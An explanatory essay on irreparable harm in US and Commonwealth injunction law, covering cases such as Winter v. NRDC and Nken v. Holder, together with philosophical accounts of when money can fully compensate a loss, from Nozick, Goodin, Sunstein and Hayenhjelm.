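# Irreparable harm in injunction law, and its use as a test of what money cannot undo

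## What a court decides before trial, and where irreparable harm comes in

A preliminary injunction is a court order, made before trial, that forbids or requires an act until the court decides the case. Irreparable harm is harm that money or other relief awarded after trial would not adequately repair. In the United States, a judge may ordinarily grant a preliminary injunction only to someone who faces irreparable harm, and other countries whose law descends from England's have similar rules. The question of whether a later payment could make up for an act also arises outside litigation. Philosophers ask it about compensation, and economists ask it about irreversible decisions. A person reviewing an AI system's proposed actions before allowing them can ask it too.

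Courts need to issue orders before trial because lawsuits are slow. A US federal case often runs for years, and in the meantime the defendant may fell the forest or publish the secret at issue. The plaintiff therefore asks for an order within weeks, sometimes days. By then the judge has sworn statements and lawyers' briefs, but she has probably heard few witnesses and has not seen documents that the parties have yet to exchange. She may be wrong about the merits, meaning who is right under the law. She could then refuse the order and let a plaintiff who was right suffer the harm, or grant it and stop a defendant's lawful activity for months.

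Money can usually make up for wrongly denying an injunction or wrongly granting one. A plaintiff who wins at trial can collect damages, the money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay for a loss. The defendant is protected by a bond, which is security that the party who obtains an injunction posts to pay the other side if the injunction proves wrong. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge sets the amount, and the federal government need not post a bond. If an injunction keeps a factory from opening a production line for a year and the factory then wins, the bond pays its lost profit, up to the amount posted. Without a bond, the factory would usually have no claim, because the plaintiff broke no law by obtaining the injunction. Irreparable harm concerns the plaintiff's side, when damages after trial would come too late or would be the wrong kind of remedy.

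Eric Brooks argues, in a law review essay on preliminary remedies, that early rulings need a test of their own because the court will get to reconsider them, and so has reason to prefer an order whose effects it can later reverse. Lawyers commonly give a different reason, that the merits are too uncertain at that stage to guide the judge. Brooks replies that judges are often unsure after a full trial too, and then they rule on their best guess. His account seems right, at least as an explanation of why repair matters. Doubt about the law gives a judge no particular reason to care whether a loss can be repaid, but the prospect of a second decision does, because that decision cannot correct a loss that nobody can repair.

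### From inadequate damages to four factors

The rule is older than this reasoning. For centuries England had two sets of courts. The common law courts mostly awarded money. The Court of Chancery, which applied a body of principles called equity, could order a person to do or stop doing something and imprison him if he disobeyed. To keep Chancery from taking over the other courts' cases, its judges came to act only where the remedy at law was inadequate. The first US Congress wrote a version of that limit into the Judiciary Act of 1789. Since 1938 the same federal judge has been able to award damages or an injunction in a single suit, so the limit is no longer needed to divide cases between courts, but it has survived. Lawyers still use the phrase "adequate remedy at law" to mean damages that are good enough to make an injunction unnecessary.

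The version that federal judges now recite comes from a dispute about naval sonar, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), as published by Justia. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

1. that he is likely to succeed on the merits;
2. that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
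3. that the balance of equities, roughly the hardship to each side, tips in his favour;
4. that an injunction is in the public interest.

The Navy had planned 14 training exercises off southern California, in waters that hold at least 37 species of marine mammals. Crews would use mid-frequency active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, to practise finding quiet diesel-electric submarines. Environmental groups sued, mainly on the procedural ground that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before starting. The Navy had written only a shorter assessment, in which it found no significant impact but predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and some 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. It replied that its estimates were cautious, and that 40 years of sonar training in those waters had produced no documented injury to any animal.

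The trial judge first banned the sonar outright, then replaced the ban with six restrictions on instructions from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The Navy challenged two of them. One required it to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a vessel, instead of the 200 yards the Navy already used. The other required it to cut the sonar's power by 75 per cent in certain water conditions that help submarines hide. The Ninth Circuit upheld both, applying its own rule that a plaintiff with a strong case on the merits had to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

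Roberts called that standard too lenient. He reasoned that an injunction before trial is an extraordinary remedy, which a court should give only on a clear showing, so irreparable harm must be likely. Lawyers cite *Winter* for this requirement, but it had little effect on the outcome of the case. The trial judge had found irreparable harm to "a near certainty", which would satisfy either standard. Roberts ruled against the plaintiffs even assuming they had shown irreparable injury, because in his view the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed harm to an unknown number of animals.

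He also pointed out that nobody had worked out how much harm would remain under the four restrictions, out of six, that the Navy had accepted by the time of the appeal. One of those four kept sonar at least 12 miles from the coast. Lawyers cite this point less often, but Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with only part of the decision, also thought the gap was important. The harm that counts for the second factor is the harm the requested order would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm from the defendant's activity.

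One argument in Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent bears directly on the likelihood requirement. An impact statement is meant to find out what harm an activity will do, so a plaintiff who complains that the government never prepared one will often be poorly placed to prove that harm. In such cases, she wanted judges to accept weaker proof of harm if the legal violation was nearly certain. Roberts answered that sonar training was not a new activity with unknown effects. Ginsburg replied that the Navy's proposed "surge" strategy would let it run two major exercises at once, so the past 40 years were a poor guide. Her argument seems the stronger one for activities without a track record, and Roberts's opinion leaves some room for it there, since he treated the long record as relevant.

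### Whether one strong factor can make up for a weak one

Ginsburg was defending the sliding scale. She wrote that courts of equity had never required a fixed amount of probable success or injury, and she did not read the majority as ending that practice. US appeals courts have disagreed about this ever since. According to a teaching note in H2O's *A. L. K. Corp. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, part of an open casebook, the Fifth Circuit treats all four considerations as prerequisites, while the Ninth allows a strong showing on one to compensate for a weaker showing on another.

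*Winter* clearly addressed only one of the two forms of sliding scale. Before 2008 the Ninth Circuit let strong merits make up for doubtful harm, and Roberts rejected that. The Ninth Circuit still lets severe hardship make up for doubtful merits. A plaintiff there may obtain an injunction by raising "serious questions" about the law, without showing that he will probably win, if the balance of hardships tips sharply his way and irreparable harm is likely. The Tenth Circuit has given up its similar rule, so a motion to halt logging might succeed in Arizona and fail in Utah. Defenders of the flexible rule argue that a judge in the first weeks of a novel case cannot honestly say who will probably win, and that a forest cut down in the meantime cannot be restored. The opposing view is that a court should not restrain people at the request of someone who will probably lose. Both rules require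 the plaintiff to show likely irreparable harm, so the dispute is chiefly about how strong a showing he must make on the merits.

Judges have also disagreed about how precisely they can estimate whether a plaintiff is "likely" to succeed. In 2025 a Fourth Circuit panel suggested that when a plaintiff must win on several independent issues, courts should multiply the probabilities of success on each. If there are five independent issues and a 75 per cent chance on each, the overall chance is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24 per cent. The full court disavowed the method in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), a case about access to personal data held by the government. Judge Toby Heytens doubted the value of asking judges to distinguish a 75 per cent chance from one of 70 or 80. He also noted that the panel never explained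 what makes two legal issues independent, or what to do when success on one changes the odds on another.

### The same phrase after trial and on appeal

Judges also consider irreparable harm when deciding whether to grant a permanent injunction, which a court issues after it has decided the case. *Winter* treats the standard as essentially the same, except that the plaintiff must have actually succeeded on the merits. The Court had set out a four-part test for permanent injunctions two years earlier, in the patent case *eBay v. MercExchange*. At this stage the judge knows who won, and she asks whether damages would be an adequate remedy for what the defendant would otherwise go on doing. A plaintiff who has won may still be refused an injunction. Roberts added in *Winter* that a permanent injunction with the two sonar restrictions would also have been wrong, because the plaintiffs' claim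 was that the Navy owed the public a study, and a court could order the study without stopping the training.

A stay is an order that suspends another court's order, or an agency's rule, while it is under review. The leading case is *Nken v. Holder* (2009, on FindLaw). Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, asked an appeals court to put off his deportation while it considered his case. An immigration statute allowed courts to "enjoin" a deportation only on clear and convincing evidence that it was unlawful. Roberts, again writing for the Court, held that this limit does not apply to stays, because an injunction tells a person what to do or not to do, while a stay temporarily removes the legal force of the order on which officials are acting. The appeals court should therefore apply the traditional factors for a stay, which closely resemble those in *Winter*: a strong showing on the merits,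 irreparable injury to the applicant, injury to the other parties, and the public interest. The first two matter most, and as in *Winter*, a mere possibility of irreparable injury is not enough.

Roberts then held that deportation, though a "serious burden", is not categorically irreparable, because the law had changed. Until 1996, a person's court case lapsed when he left the country, so deportation destroyed the claim that the court was considering. Congress ended that rule, and a deported person can now continue his case from abroad. If he wins, Roberts wrote, the government can help him return and restore his former immigration status.

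The Court had taken the second half of that reasoning on trust from the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General's information about how the immigration agency handled deportations turned out to be false, as Blackman (2013) recalls, and the government admitted the error. *Seeking a Judicial Stay of Removal in the Court of Appeals* (2012), a practice advisory for immigration lawyers, calls this a misrepresentation and includes a sample motion for clients facing removal. The legal principle in *Nken* survives the mistake, but its application to deportation looks much weaker. The fact that officials could undo a harm is a fair reason for a court to call it reparable only if they actually do undo it.

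In stay cases the applicant is often the government, which asks a higher court to lift an injunction against one of its policies. In *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government*, Yaradi (2026) criticises the Supreme Court's 2025 decisions on such requests. Yaradi argues that the Court's balancing has generally relied on a flawed view of when an injunction irreparably harms the government, so the challenger must clearly prevail on the merits to keep the injunction in force.

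### The harm must come before the ruling

The applicant must be likely to suffer the irreparable harm before the court can decide the merits, according to the treatise passage that Roberts relied on in *Winter*. Harm that would come later does not justify an early order, even if it would be permanent, because the court can still prevent it in its final judgment.

A 2024 dispute over a federal rule on power plant emissions illustrates this limit. States, power companies and mining interests asked the Supreme Court to stay the rule while they challenged it in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. They warned that without a stay power companies would face "irreversible decisions about plant closures" and enormous costs that they could not recover (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court allows EPA emissions rule to stand while litigation continues*). On 16 October the Court refused without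 giving reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2024), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, added a one-paragraph statement in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Kavanaugh thought the challengers had a strong likelihood of success on at least some of their claims. But they did not need to start compliance work until June 2025, and he expected the appeals court to rule before then, so he considered them unlikely to suffer irreparable harm before that ruling. They could return to the Supreme Court afterwards if circumstances warranted.

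Kavanaugh compared the date compliance work had to start with the date the appeals court was likely to rule. He did not dispute that closing a plant is irreversible. A court can therefore stop a harm from counting as irreparable by ruling sooner, and an agency can do the same by setting a later deadline. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, observes that the Environmental Protection Agency had set deadlines that left time for some judicial review and that the appeals court had expedited the case. Using the start of compliance work rather than the deadline for finishing it matters because a company that must order equipment years ahead may be committed long before the rule formally binds it.

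It is uncertain how firmly the Supreme Court holds to this limit. Kavanaugh spoke for two justices, and Justice Clarence Thomas would have granted the stay. Vladeck wrote the next day, in the newsletter post *Bonus 103*, that the statement was exactly right on the law but hard to reconcile with opinions Kavanaugh and Gorsuch had written or joined that April and June.

### Irreparable and grave

As a legal term, "irreparable" describes whether a remedy will work, regardless of the size of the loss, although in ordinary speech the word suggests disaster. A supplier who breaks a contract may cost a manufacturer $400 million, but if the supplier is solvent and the accounts are clear, a judgment for that amount with interest repairs the loss. Erasing the only recording of a dead parent's voice causes almost no financial loss, but no judgment can bring the recording back. A loss of $200 can also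 be irreparable if a rule of law bars the victim from ever recovering it.

The size of a harm matters under the third and fourth factors, where the judge weighs hardships and the public interest. In *Nken*, the Court found that a grave harm was not irreparable by its nature. In *Winter*, the Court was willing to assume irreparable harm but found it outweighed.

Irreparable harm is easily confused with grave harm because its clearest cases, such as the loss of life or limb, are also grave. Some courts have also combined the two ideas deliberately. In *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985), the District of Columbia Circuit required an injury to be "both certain and great" to count as irreparable. Under that wording, a judge may refuse relief to a plaintiff whose loss is permanent but small, even though the loss is irreparable by the plain definition.

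## What full compensation would require

A judge who must decide whether damages would be adequate needs some idea of what it means to make a loss good. The usual philosophical definition comes from Robert Nozick's defence of a minimal state, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In Nozick's account, a payment fully compensates a person for another's act if he is no worse off, with the act and the payment, than he would have been with neither. Economists express this through the indifference curve, a line joining all the combinations of goods that a person regards as equally good. Full compensation puts the victim on a curve at least as high as the one he would have occupied if nobody had harmed him. The smallest payment that does this satisfies

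U(w + C, after harm) = U(w, before harm)

where U is how well off the person is by his own reckoning, w is his wealth and C is the payment.

"Before harm" is a simplification, because compensation is measured against the life the victim would otherwise have had, which nobody can observe. Nozick admits that he ignores this general problem, but he mentions some particular ones. If a lorry destroys a shop that was already losing its customers, the owner's baseline might be the trade he had that morning or the bankruptcy he was heading for. The date of the comparison matters too. A victim who has had years to recover may settle for less than he would have wanted on the day, and a rule that used the later figure would make harming people cheaper. Nozick tentatively proposes that the wrongdoer owes what a reasonably prudent victim would have lost, so a shopkeeper who could have rented a stall the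 next week cannot claim a full year's lost trade. Courts limit damages in much the same way.

### When no payment is large enough

Nothing in the definition guarantees that C exists. Suppose a person's wellbeing is

U = (1 − e^(−w/100,000)) + h

where h covers health and whatever else money does not supply. The part in brackets grows with wealth, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and it never reaches 1. Someone with $100,000 already gets about 0.63 from money, so further money can add at most 0.37.

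Now an injury lowers h by 0.2. The payment has to raise the part in brackets by the same amount, which means that e^(−1) − e^(−(100,000 + C)/100,000) must equal 0.2. Solving for C gives about $78,000. Worse injuries call for disproportionately larger payments, until no payment is enough:

| Fall in h | Payment that restores U |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about $32,000 |
| 0.2 | about $78,000 |
| 0.3 | about $169,000 |
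| 0.35 | about $302,000 |
| 0.4 | none |

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the ceiling. If wellbeing rose with the logarithm of wealth, which has no ceiling, about $49,000 would compensate for a fall of 0.4. A ceiling is plausible for many injuries, since there is only so much that money can do for someone in constant pain, but it is an assumption and could be wrong for a given person. The example does show that a harm can be beyond compensation without being infinitely bad, because the loss of 0.4 is finite and on the same scale as the benefits of money.

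The answer also depends on how rich the victim is. About $67,000 would compensate for the same fall of 0.4 if the victim started with only $20,000, because he has more left to gain from money. For someone who started with $300,000, no sum would compensate for even a fall of 0.2. A court that applied the indifference test literally might therefore have to call the same injury reparable for a poor victim and irreparable for a rich one.

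### Replacing the means or changing the ends

On the indifference test, any way of restoring the victim's old level of wellbeing is as good as any other. Robert Goodin argues in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that some ways are morally worse. Means-replacing compensation gives the victim another way to pursue the ends he already had, as when someone who has gone blind gets a sighted assistant to read and write for him. Ends-displacing compensation gives him the satisfactions of some other pursuit, as in Goodin's example of a Mediterranean cruise for someone in mourning. Either might leave the victim as well off overall as before, but the second kind would leave him well off in a different way. Goodin distinguishes both from restitution, which returns the lost thing itself.

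An economist who looked only at indifference curves would recommend whichever kind of compensation was cheaper, and Goodin expects that this would usually be the ends-displacing kind. He thinks this approach overlooks how preferences fit together. Goods substitute for each other when they serve the same purpose. In an example he takes from the economist Kelvin Lancaster, margarine can replace butter, but no amount of it can replace a Chevrolet.

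According to *The Irreplaceability of Place* (Madock, 2021), Goodin ranks ends-displacing compensation lower because victims have to rearrange their preferences around whatever they can get in exchange for what they lost. *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (Page and Heyward, 2016) draws on the same work and describes the aim of compensation as restoring the conditions in which a person can live the life he had chosen. A pianist who loses two fingers and receives a yacht may come to enjoy sailing as much as he enjoyed playing, but someone else has still chosen that pursuit for him.

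The economist can reply that the pianist is, by assumption, just as happy, and that withholding the yacht would do him no good. That is fair as a view of what to do after the accident, and Goodin agrees that people should receive ends-displacing compensation when nothing better is available. But it does not answer the objection that somebody else made the choice.

Goodin also appeals to existing practice. Researchers at Oxford in the late 1970s studied 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain, and only four or five paid anything for pain, suffering or lost faculties. Most of the support replaced income or met extra expenses. Goodin reads this as a preference for replacing like with like. This is rather weak evidence of a moral preference, because lost wages are much easier to measure than pain, and a government short of money might leave out pain for that reason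 alone.

#### A car, a limb, a homeland and a life

Money can easily compensate most owners for a wrecked car because they can buy a replacement. They use the car to get around, so the price of a similar one, plus the cost of hiring a car in the meantime, restores both their means of transport and their wellbeing. But if an owner's late father had rebuilt the engine by hand, part of the loss is of a different kind, which the market price does not cover.

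An artificial leg replaces some of what a lost leg did, but it does not restore sensation and may not let its owner run. Damages beyond the cost of the artificial leg pay for other satisfactions, and whether they return him to his old indifference curve depends on what he cared about. Money can also fail because the victim cannot buy what he needs. Goodin imagines a man who used to attend city council meetings and can no longer climb the stairs. He needs a wheelchair ramp, but he cannot simply buy one because the building belongs to the council. Courts do award damages for lost limbs after trial, but by then they usually have nothing better to give, so the awards do not show that damages fully compensate for the loss.

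Madock tests both of Goodin's forms of compensation on the loss of a homeland. He has in mind island states such as Tuvalu and Kiribati, which rising seas may make uninhabitable. Other scholars have proposed giving displaced islanders a right to relocate, a passport to settle in a country of their choice, and land from polluting states where they could govern themselves again. Madock objects that these proposals replace what a homeland does for people but not the particular place, which connects them to their past and which they value because it is theirs. He thinks even a perfect replica would fall short. He concludes that neither form of compensation can succeed, and that offering people money may insult them.

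This seems too sweeping. New territory would replace some of what the islanders had, such as a secure place to live and the power to make their own laws, and Madock himself accepts that they will need somewhere to go. Page and Heyward describe what is missing more exactly by distinguishing a means to an end from a constituent of it, which is one of the things the end consists of. In a 2005 petition about climate change, Inuit groups raised the decline of the caribou that some Inuit hunt. As a source of food, caribou are a means, and food from a shop could replace them. But the petitioners also described the hunt as a key part of Inuit life, with its own skills and knowledge, which shop food cannot replace. A homeland is likewise both a means and a constituent, and compensation can make up only for the losses that have substitutes.

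Page and Heyward suggest identifying the kind of loss by listening to how people describe what is at stake. Someone who regards a stretch of land as sacred can recount how it became sacred and what has happened there, while someone who merely uses it will talk about its uses. This sounds workable in ordinary conversation but would be less reliable in a lawsuit, where a claimant has a reason to give the first kind of account.

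Death defeats the indifference test in a different way. Money can do nothing for the victim, so no C satisfies the equation. The damages go to his family. They can replace his earnings, which were a means to ends the family still has, but nothing can replace the person they lost. Madock quotes the philosopher Rebecca Buxton's remark that no amount of money could compensate for the death of a loved one. The cruise in Goodin's example might do the widow good, but it would not restore any part of what she had with her husband.

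### Incommensurable losses

People often explain such failures by calling a life or a homeland priceless. Goodin rejects two interpretations of this claim. The first is that the loss is infinite. If so, nobody should accept the smallest reduction in the priceless thing for any gain in something else, but hardly anyone lives like that. Parents who love their children still accept the risk of driving them to the seaside. The second is that the loss and the money are incommensurable, so nobody could know whether a payment was enough. Goodin objects that this makes hard choices look easy. In his example, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student is torn between joining the Resistance and staying with his aged mother. If neither option were better, the student could flip a coin, but most people think he is right to agonise.

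The second complaint depends on what "incommensurable" means. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) uses the word for goods that are qualitatively distinct. People do not value a friendship or a child in the way they value a sum of money, and someone who did would have an odd idea of what a friendship is. Sunstein does not claim that such goods are infinitely valuable or that nobody can choose between them. People will spend only so much to see their friends, and they take some precautions for their children but skip others. On this account the student can compare his options and still find the choice hard, so Goodin's objection applies to a stronger claim than Sunstein makes.

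Sunstein also argues that these trade-offs do not make the goods interchangeable. Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad that pays $30,000 a year more because she wants to stay near her friends, but would have taken it if the raise had been $60,000. An observer can infer roughly how much extra pay would have moved her, but not that she would have lost nothing by taking it. She would have given up one good for another, and could reasonably miss her friends while being glad she went.

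Trade-offs are especially misleading when they involve risk. In the worked example, no payment could restore the person's wellbeing after an injury lowered it by 0.4. Yet if he weighs outcomes by their probability, he would accept a 1 in 100 chance of that injury for about $1,100 in advance. Multiplying that amount by 100 would wrongly suggest that $110,000 could compensate him for the injury. The amount people accept for a small risk is therefore poor evidence that money could compensate them for the harm itself.

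A loss can fail the indifference test without being incommensurable with money, as in the example, where no sum is enough even though everything is on a single scale. Conversely, a man might sincerely be indifferent between keeping the house he grew up in and having $2 million, and still think the house is nothing like money. With that sum, he would be fully compensated in Nozick's sense for a loss that is incommensurable in Sunstein's. Sunstein concedes that his account does not determine what monetary figure to put on a loss, and that qualitatively distinct goods may be at stake on both sides of a decision. The account does explain why a victim who has received a sufficient sum can still truthfully say that something is gone.

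### Whether payment makes a harm permissible

The possibility of full compensation does not settle whether anyone may inflict a harm and pay for it. Goodin's *Theories of compensation* (2010 online edition), the chapter that distinguishes the two forms of compensation, also sorts public policies into three groups. A government may carry out some policies without paying the people who lose by them, such as closing an unsanitary restaurant. It may carry out others only if it pays, and some it may not carry out even then. Under the argument at issue, no harm that can be fully compensated would belong in the third group.

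Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, sets the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A person is indifferent between suffering no harm and suffering a harm with compensation.
2. If he is indifferent between the two, he does not mind the harm with compensation.
3. So he does not mind the harm with compensation.
4. If he does not mind it, it is permissible.
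5. So someone else may harm him, provided that she fully compensates him.

The first premise is false for any loss that no payment can compensate for. Where it is true, someone planning the harm will have trouble knowing that it is, because the victim cannot live through both alternatives and compare them. Many people also prefer what they already have to an equally good replacement.

Hayenhjelm thinks the fourth step is the weakest. It seems plausible because of cases like taking a partner's umbrella on a wet morning because he would not mind. In that case the borrower is presuming consent, and she has grounds to do so because he has lent her things before. Consent is different from preference. A voter who has read only one candidate's programme may prefer that candidate today, but this does not allow anyone else to cast her vote, because she is entitled to decide when she knows enough to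 choose. Hayenhjelm quotes a similar objection that Peter Railton made to Nozick in 1985, that someone who acts on another's presumed preferences has pre-empted his actual will.

#### Who keeps the gain, and who is afraid

Nozick gives reasons against allowing every violation that is fully compensated. He sets aside the problem of collecting the money and asks what would be wrong with such a system if every violator paid.

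Nozick worries that full compensation would let one side take all the gains from an exchange. Suppose a film company would pay up to $10,000 to use a garden for a week, and the owner would accept anything above $1,000. If they have to negotiate, they may settle at any figure in between. If the company may use the garden without asking and then pay full compensation, it pays $1,000 and keeps the $9,000 gain. Nozick sees no reason why every exchange should take place at the price one side likes best. A law could instead require the price the two would have agreed on, which he calls market compensation, but the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate. The argument is persuasive wherever negotiation is possible, but less so for a crew who tie up at a stranger's dock to save their ship in a storm.

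Nozick's other reason is that people fear some harms even when they are sure of being compensated, so a law that allowed assault in exchange for payment would leave everyone anxious. The attacker would pay his victim, perhaps including something for the victim's fear, but he would pay nothing to the many others who were afraid and were never attacked. Permitting assaults therefore does more harm than the victims suffer, and compensating every victim in full would not cover it. This objection applies only to harms that people fear. Few people would be anxious under a rule that let strangers scratch their cars and pay for the repair.

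#### Compensation as a price

Railton's second objection would still hold if nobody were afraid and both sides shared the gains. He wrote that under such a system "compensation is nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm gives the example of the Bullingdon Club, a student dining society whose members reputedly wrecked restaurants after their annual dinners and paid generously for the damage. The restaurateurs may have come out ahead, but the members plainly thought they could do as they liked to anyone they could afford to pay. The objection also explains why the poorer victim's case in the worked example is troubling. If a harm is permissible whenever compensation leaves the victim indifferent to it, people with little money become the cheapest to harm, and Hayenhjelm warns that the rule would license exploiting those whose basic needs go unmet.

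A court that refuses an injunction because damages would be adequate does not make the defendant's conduct lawful, since he may still lose at trial and have to stop. But for a rich defendant whose profits exceed the likely award, the refusal may in practice be little different from setting a price for the conduct.

Hayenhjelm argues that the argument from indifference confuses a harm with a wrong. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, Anderson is harmed by losing it, which could also have happened by accident. Olsson also wrongs Anderson by violating Anderson's right to the bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the loss but doesn't undo the violation. Many philosophers conclude that compensation can repair only harms, and that righting a wrong also takes an apology or a punishment.

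She disagrees with them because she thinks a payment can itself be an apology. A wrongful act expresses roughly the view that the victim's rights do not count, and a later act can take that back. She describes a child who breaks an antique gramophone he knew he should not touch, and who offers the owner his entire seashell collection. The shells are worth far less than the damage, but they show that he accepts responsibility and regrets what he did. The Bullingdon Club's money covered the damage but showed none of this. She calls the shells apologetic compensation, and they right the wrong if an informed observer would find the gesture worthy of forgiveness.

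Apologetic compensation can therefore repair both the harm and the wrong, if the payment also covers the loss. The two repairs are separable, since the gramophone's owner may forgive the child completely and still have no gramophone. Hayenhjelm accepts this, arguing that righting the wrong does not require full repair of the harm, which is often impossible. Her argument is convincing about forgiveness, but her account offers little help to a judge deciding whether damages would be adequate, because the judge is concerned with the loss that remains.

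In Hayenhjelm's view, compensation promised in advance cannot justify a planned harm, because it comes without an apology. An apology includes regret and an intention not to repeat the act, and someone who has set money aside so that she can cause the harm does not regret it.

If imposing a risk without consent violates a right, almost everything people do is forbidden. Driving to work, for example, puts strangers at risk, and no driver can get the consent of every pedestrian. Nozick's approach is attractive partly because it avoids this result, since a driver could go ahead if she undertook to pay for any injury she caused. Hayenhjelm replies that whether a risk is justified depends on whether people could pursue the same good in a safer way, or give it up without increasing some other risk. In her view, compensation has the smaller role of sharing burdens fairly. If everyone has agreed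 to a nuclear power plant, for instance, the people who live beside it can reasonably expect something extra as compensation.

Goodin reaches a similar view in discussing public policy. He thinks a government should compensate the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, say with £100,000, but that using that figure beforehand to decide whether flak jackets were worth buying would be quite different. He also discusses the commission that studied sites for a third London airport and asked residents what sum would just compensate them for moving away. Eight per cent said that they would not move at any price. Goodin thinks they would probably have agreed that they would be better off, in some sense, with £5 million in place of a £5,000 house. He takes them to have meant that money does not replace lost friends. He thinks the government might still be right to build the airport, but it could not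 tell those residents that compensation left them with no grounds for complaint.

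## Losses that no payment can replace

Money cannot make up for some losses, even when the person responsible is rich, willing to pay and within the court's reach. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes how this can happen: nothing may restore the earlier state, what can be done may not be enough, or outsiders may never be able to know whether it is enough. Irreversibility alone does not distinguish these losses because, as Sunstein observed in 2008, every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction. Someone kept from work for an afternoon never gets the afternoon back, but a few hours' pay may well make up for it. Judges therefore need a further reason to find that no payment would be enough, and their reasons differ for things, bodies, natural places and secrets.

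### Land, heirlooms and works of art

Money usually can't replace a thing when the thing is unique. A baker whose supplier fails to deliver ten tonnes of flour can use damages to buy the same flour elsewhere. But each piece of land is different, so English and American courts have for centuries ordered sellers who broke a contract for land to hand the land over, a remedy called specific performance. A court orders it after deciding the case, but the judge asks much the same question as she would before trial, which is whether damages would be enough.

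The idea that every piece of land is unique suits a farm with its own spring better than a flat in a tower block. In *Centex Homes v. Boag* (1974), a developer asked the court to make a couple complete their purchase of a flat in a New Jersey high-rise. They had withdrawn when the husband's employer moved him to Chicago. The judge refused because the building held hundreds of nearly identical flats, which the developer sold from models at scheduled prices, so damages would cover any loss. The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Semelhago v. Paramadevan* (1996). Justice John Sopinka observed that houses are now mass-produced like other consumer goods, and he thought that a buyer who wants a court to enforce a sale should have to show that no substitute is readily available. His remark did not decide the case, because the buyer had chosen to take damages.

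Courts have long given similar protection to some movable things. In *Pusey v. Pusey* (1684), Chancery let the heir to an English estate sue for the return of an ancient horn. According to family tradition, his ancestors had received the horn as the token of their title to the land. A common law court could have made the holder pay for it, but the money would not have bought another horn with that history. Judges have also said that money cannot replace rare works of art.

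It is less clear whether "unique" describes the thing or its owner's attachment to it. *Cohen v. Roche* (1927) concerned a set of rare, genuine eighteenth-century Hepplewhite chairs. The buyer was a furniture dealer who meant to resell them at a profit, and the English judge treated the chairs as ordinary articles of commerce and awarded only damages. In *Houseman v. Dare* (2009), by contrast, an engaged couple had separated, and the woman said her former fiancé had agreed she would keep their pug. The trial judge awarded her $1,500, the dog's value, reasoning that a court could not order the return of a pet. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed. It compared pets to heirlooms and works of art that people are strongly attached to, and held that a court could order the man to keep his promise.

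The claimants' purposes explain the two results better than rarity does. Rarity cannot explain them, because breeders sell many pugs and very few Hepplewhite chairs survive. The dealer wanted a profit, which damages would give him, while Houseman wanted the dog she had lived with, which another pug would not have replaced. Goodin's distinction between replacing someone's means and displacing his ends leads to the same answer. On this view, a thing is unique to a person if nothing he could buy would serve the purposes it served for him. Rarity is evidence, but not proof, that no such substitute exists.

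This account is difficult to apply because attachment is hard to prove. A claimant who wants a high settlement has good reason to profess an attachment he does not feel, and a judge cannot directly check whether he is sincere. The old rule that all land is unique makes such proof unnecessary, but some flats are not unique. Courts seem to have compromised by looking for signs that are hard to fake, such as long possession, a family connection or the absence of any plan to sell. Some sincere claimants will lack these signs, such as someone who has just bought a thing he has wanted all his life.

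### Life and health

Money cannot restore a life, and showing this requires no argument about uniqueness. Courts also treat serious injury and delayed treatment as irreparable harm, because later payment cannot take away pain a patient has already suffered or restore an amputated foot. In *Harris v. Board of Supervisors* (2004), Los Angeles County planned to save money by closing a rehabilitation hospital and removing 100 beds from another hospital. Chronically ill patients who depended on the county for care sued. The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against the cuts, after evidence that patients would face delays leading to infection, amputation and death, which the county could not have undone by paying damages later.

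*City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) shows that a grave injury does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to an injunction. Police officers had stopped Adolph Lyons for a broken tail light and, by his account, choked him unconscious although he offered no resistance. He asked for an order forbidding the police to use chokeholds except against a threat of death or serious injury. According to Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent, at least 16 people had died after Los Angeles police used chokeholds on them since 1975. The Supreme Court nevertheless refused the injunction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Lyons could sue for damages for the past choking but had not shown a real and immediate threat that officers would choke him again.

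The majority accepted that a chokehold can cause irreparable harm, but asked how likely this plaintiff was to suffer it. If officers choke a few hundred people a year in a city of three million, someone will almost certainly suffer a grave injury, but each resident who sues can show only a tiny chance of being that person. The patients in *Harris* did not have this problem because they were already ill and already used the hospitals.

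The test has a serious weakness where a policy spreads a small risk of death over many people. Nobody can identify the victims before they are hurt, and an injunction cannot help them afterwards. The majority answered that courts should not supervise a police force at the request of someone it is unlikely to injure again. That answer concerns the proper role of judges, and the deaths would still be irreparable.

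### Natural environments

Environmental plaintiffs have relied on injunctions since the nuisance suits of the industrial era. Mach (2019) recounts that courts in those suits could order polluters to stop where damages and fines were inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the modern rationale in *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), writing that money can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, which is often permanent or at least long-lasting. The Court concluded that if such injury is sufficiently likely, the balance of harms will usually favour an injunction.

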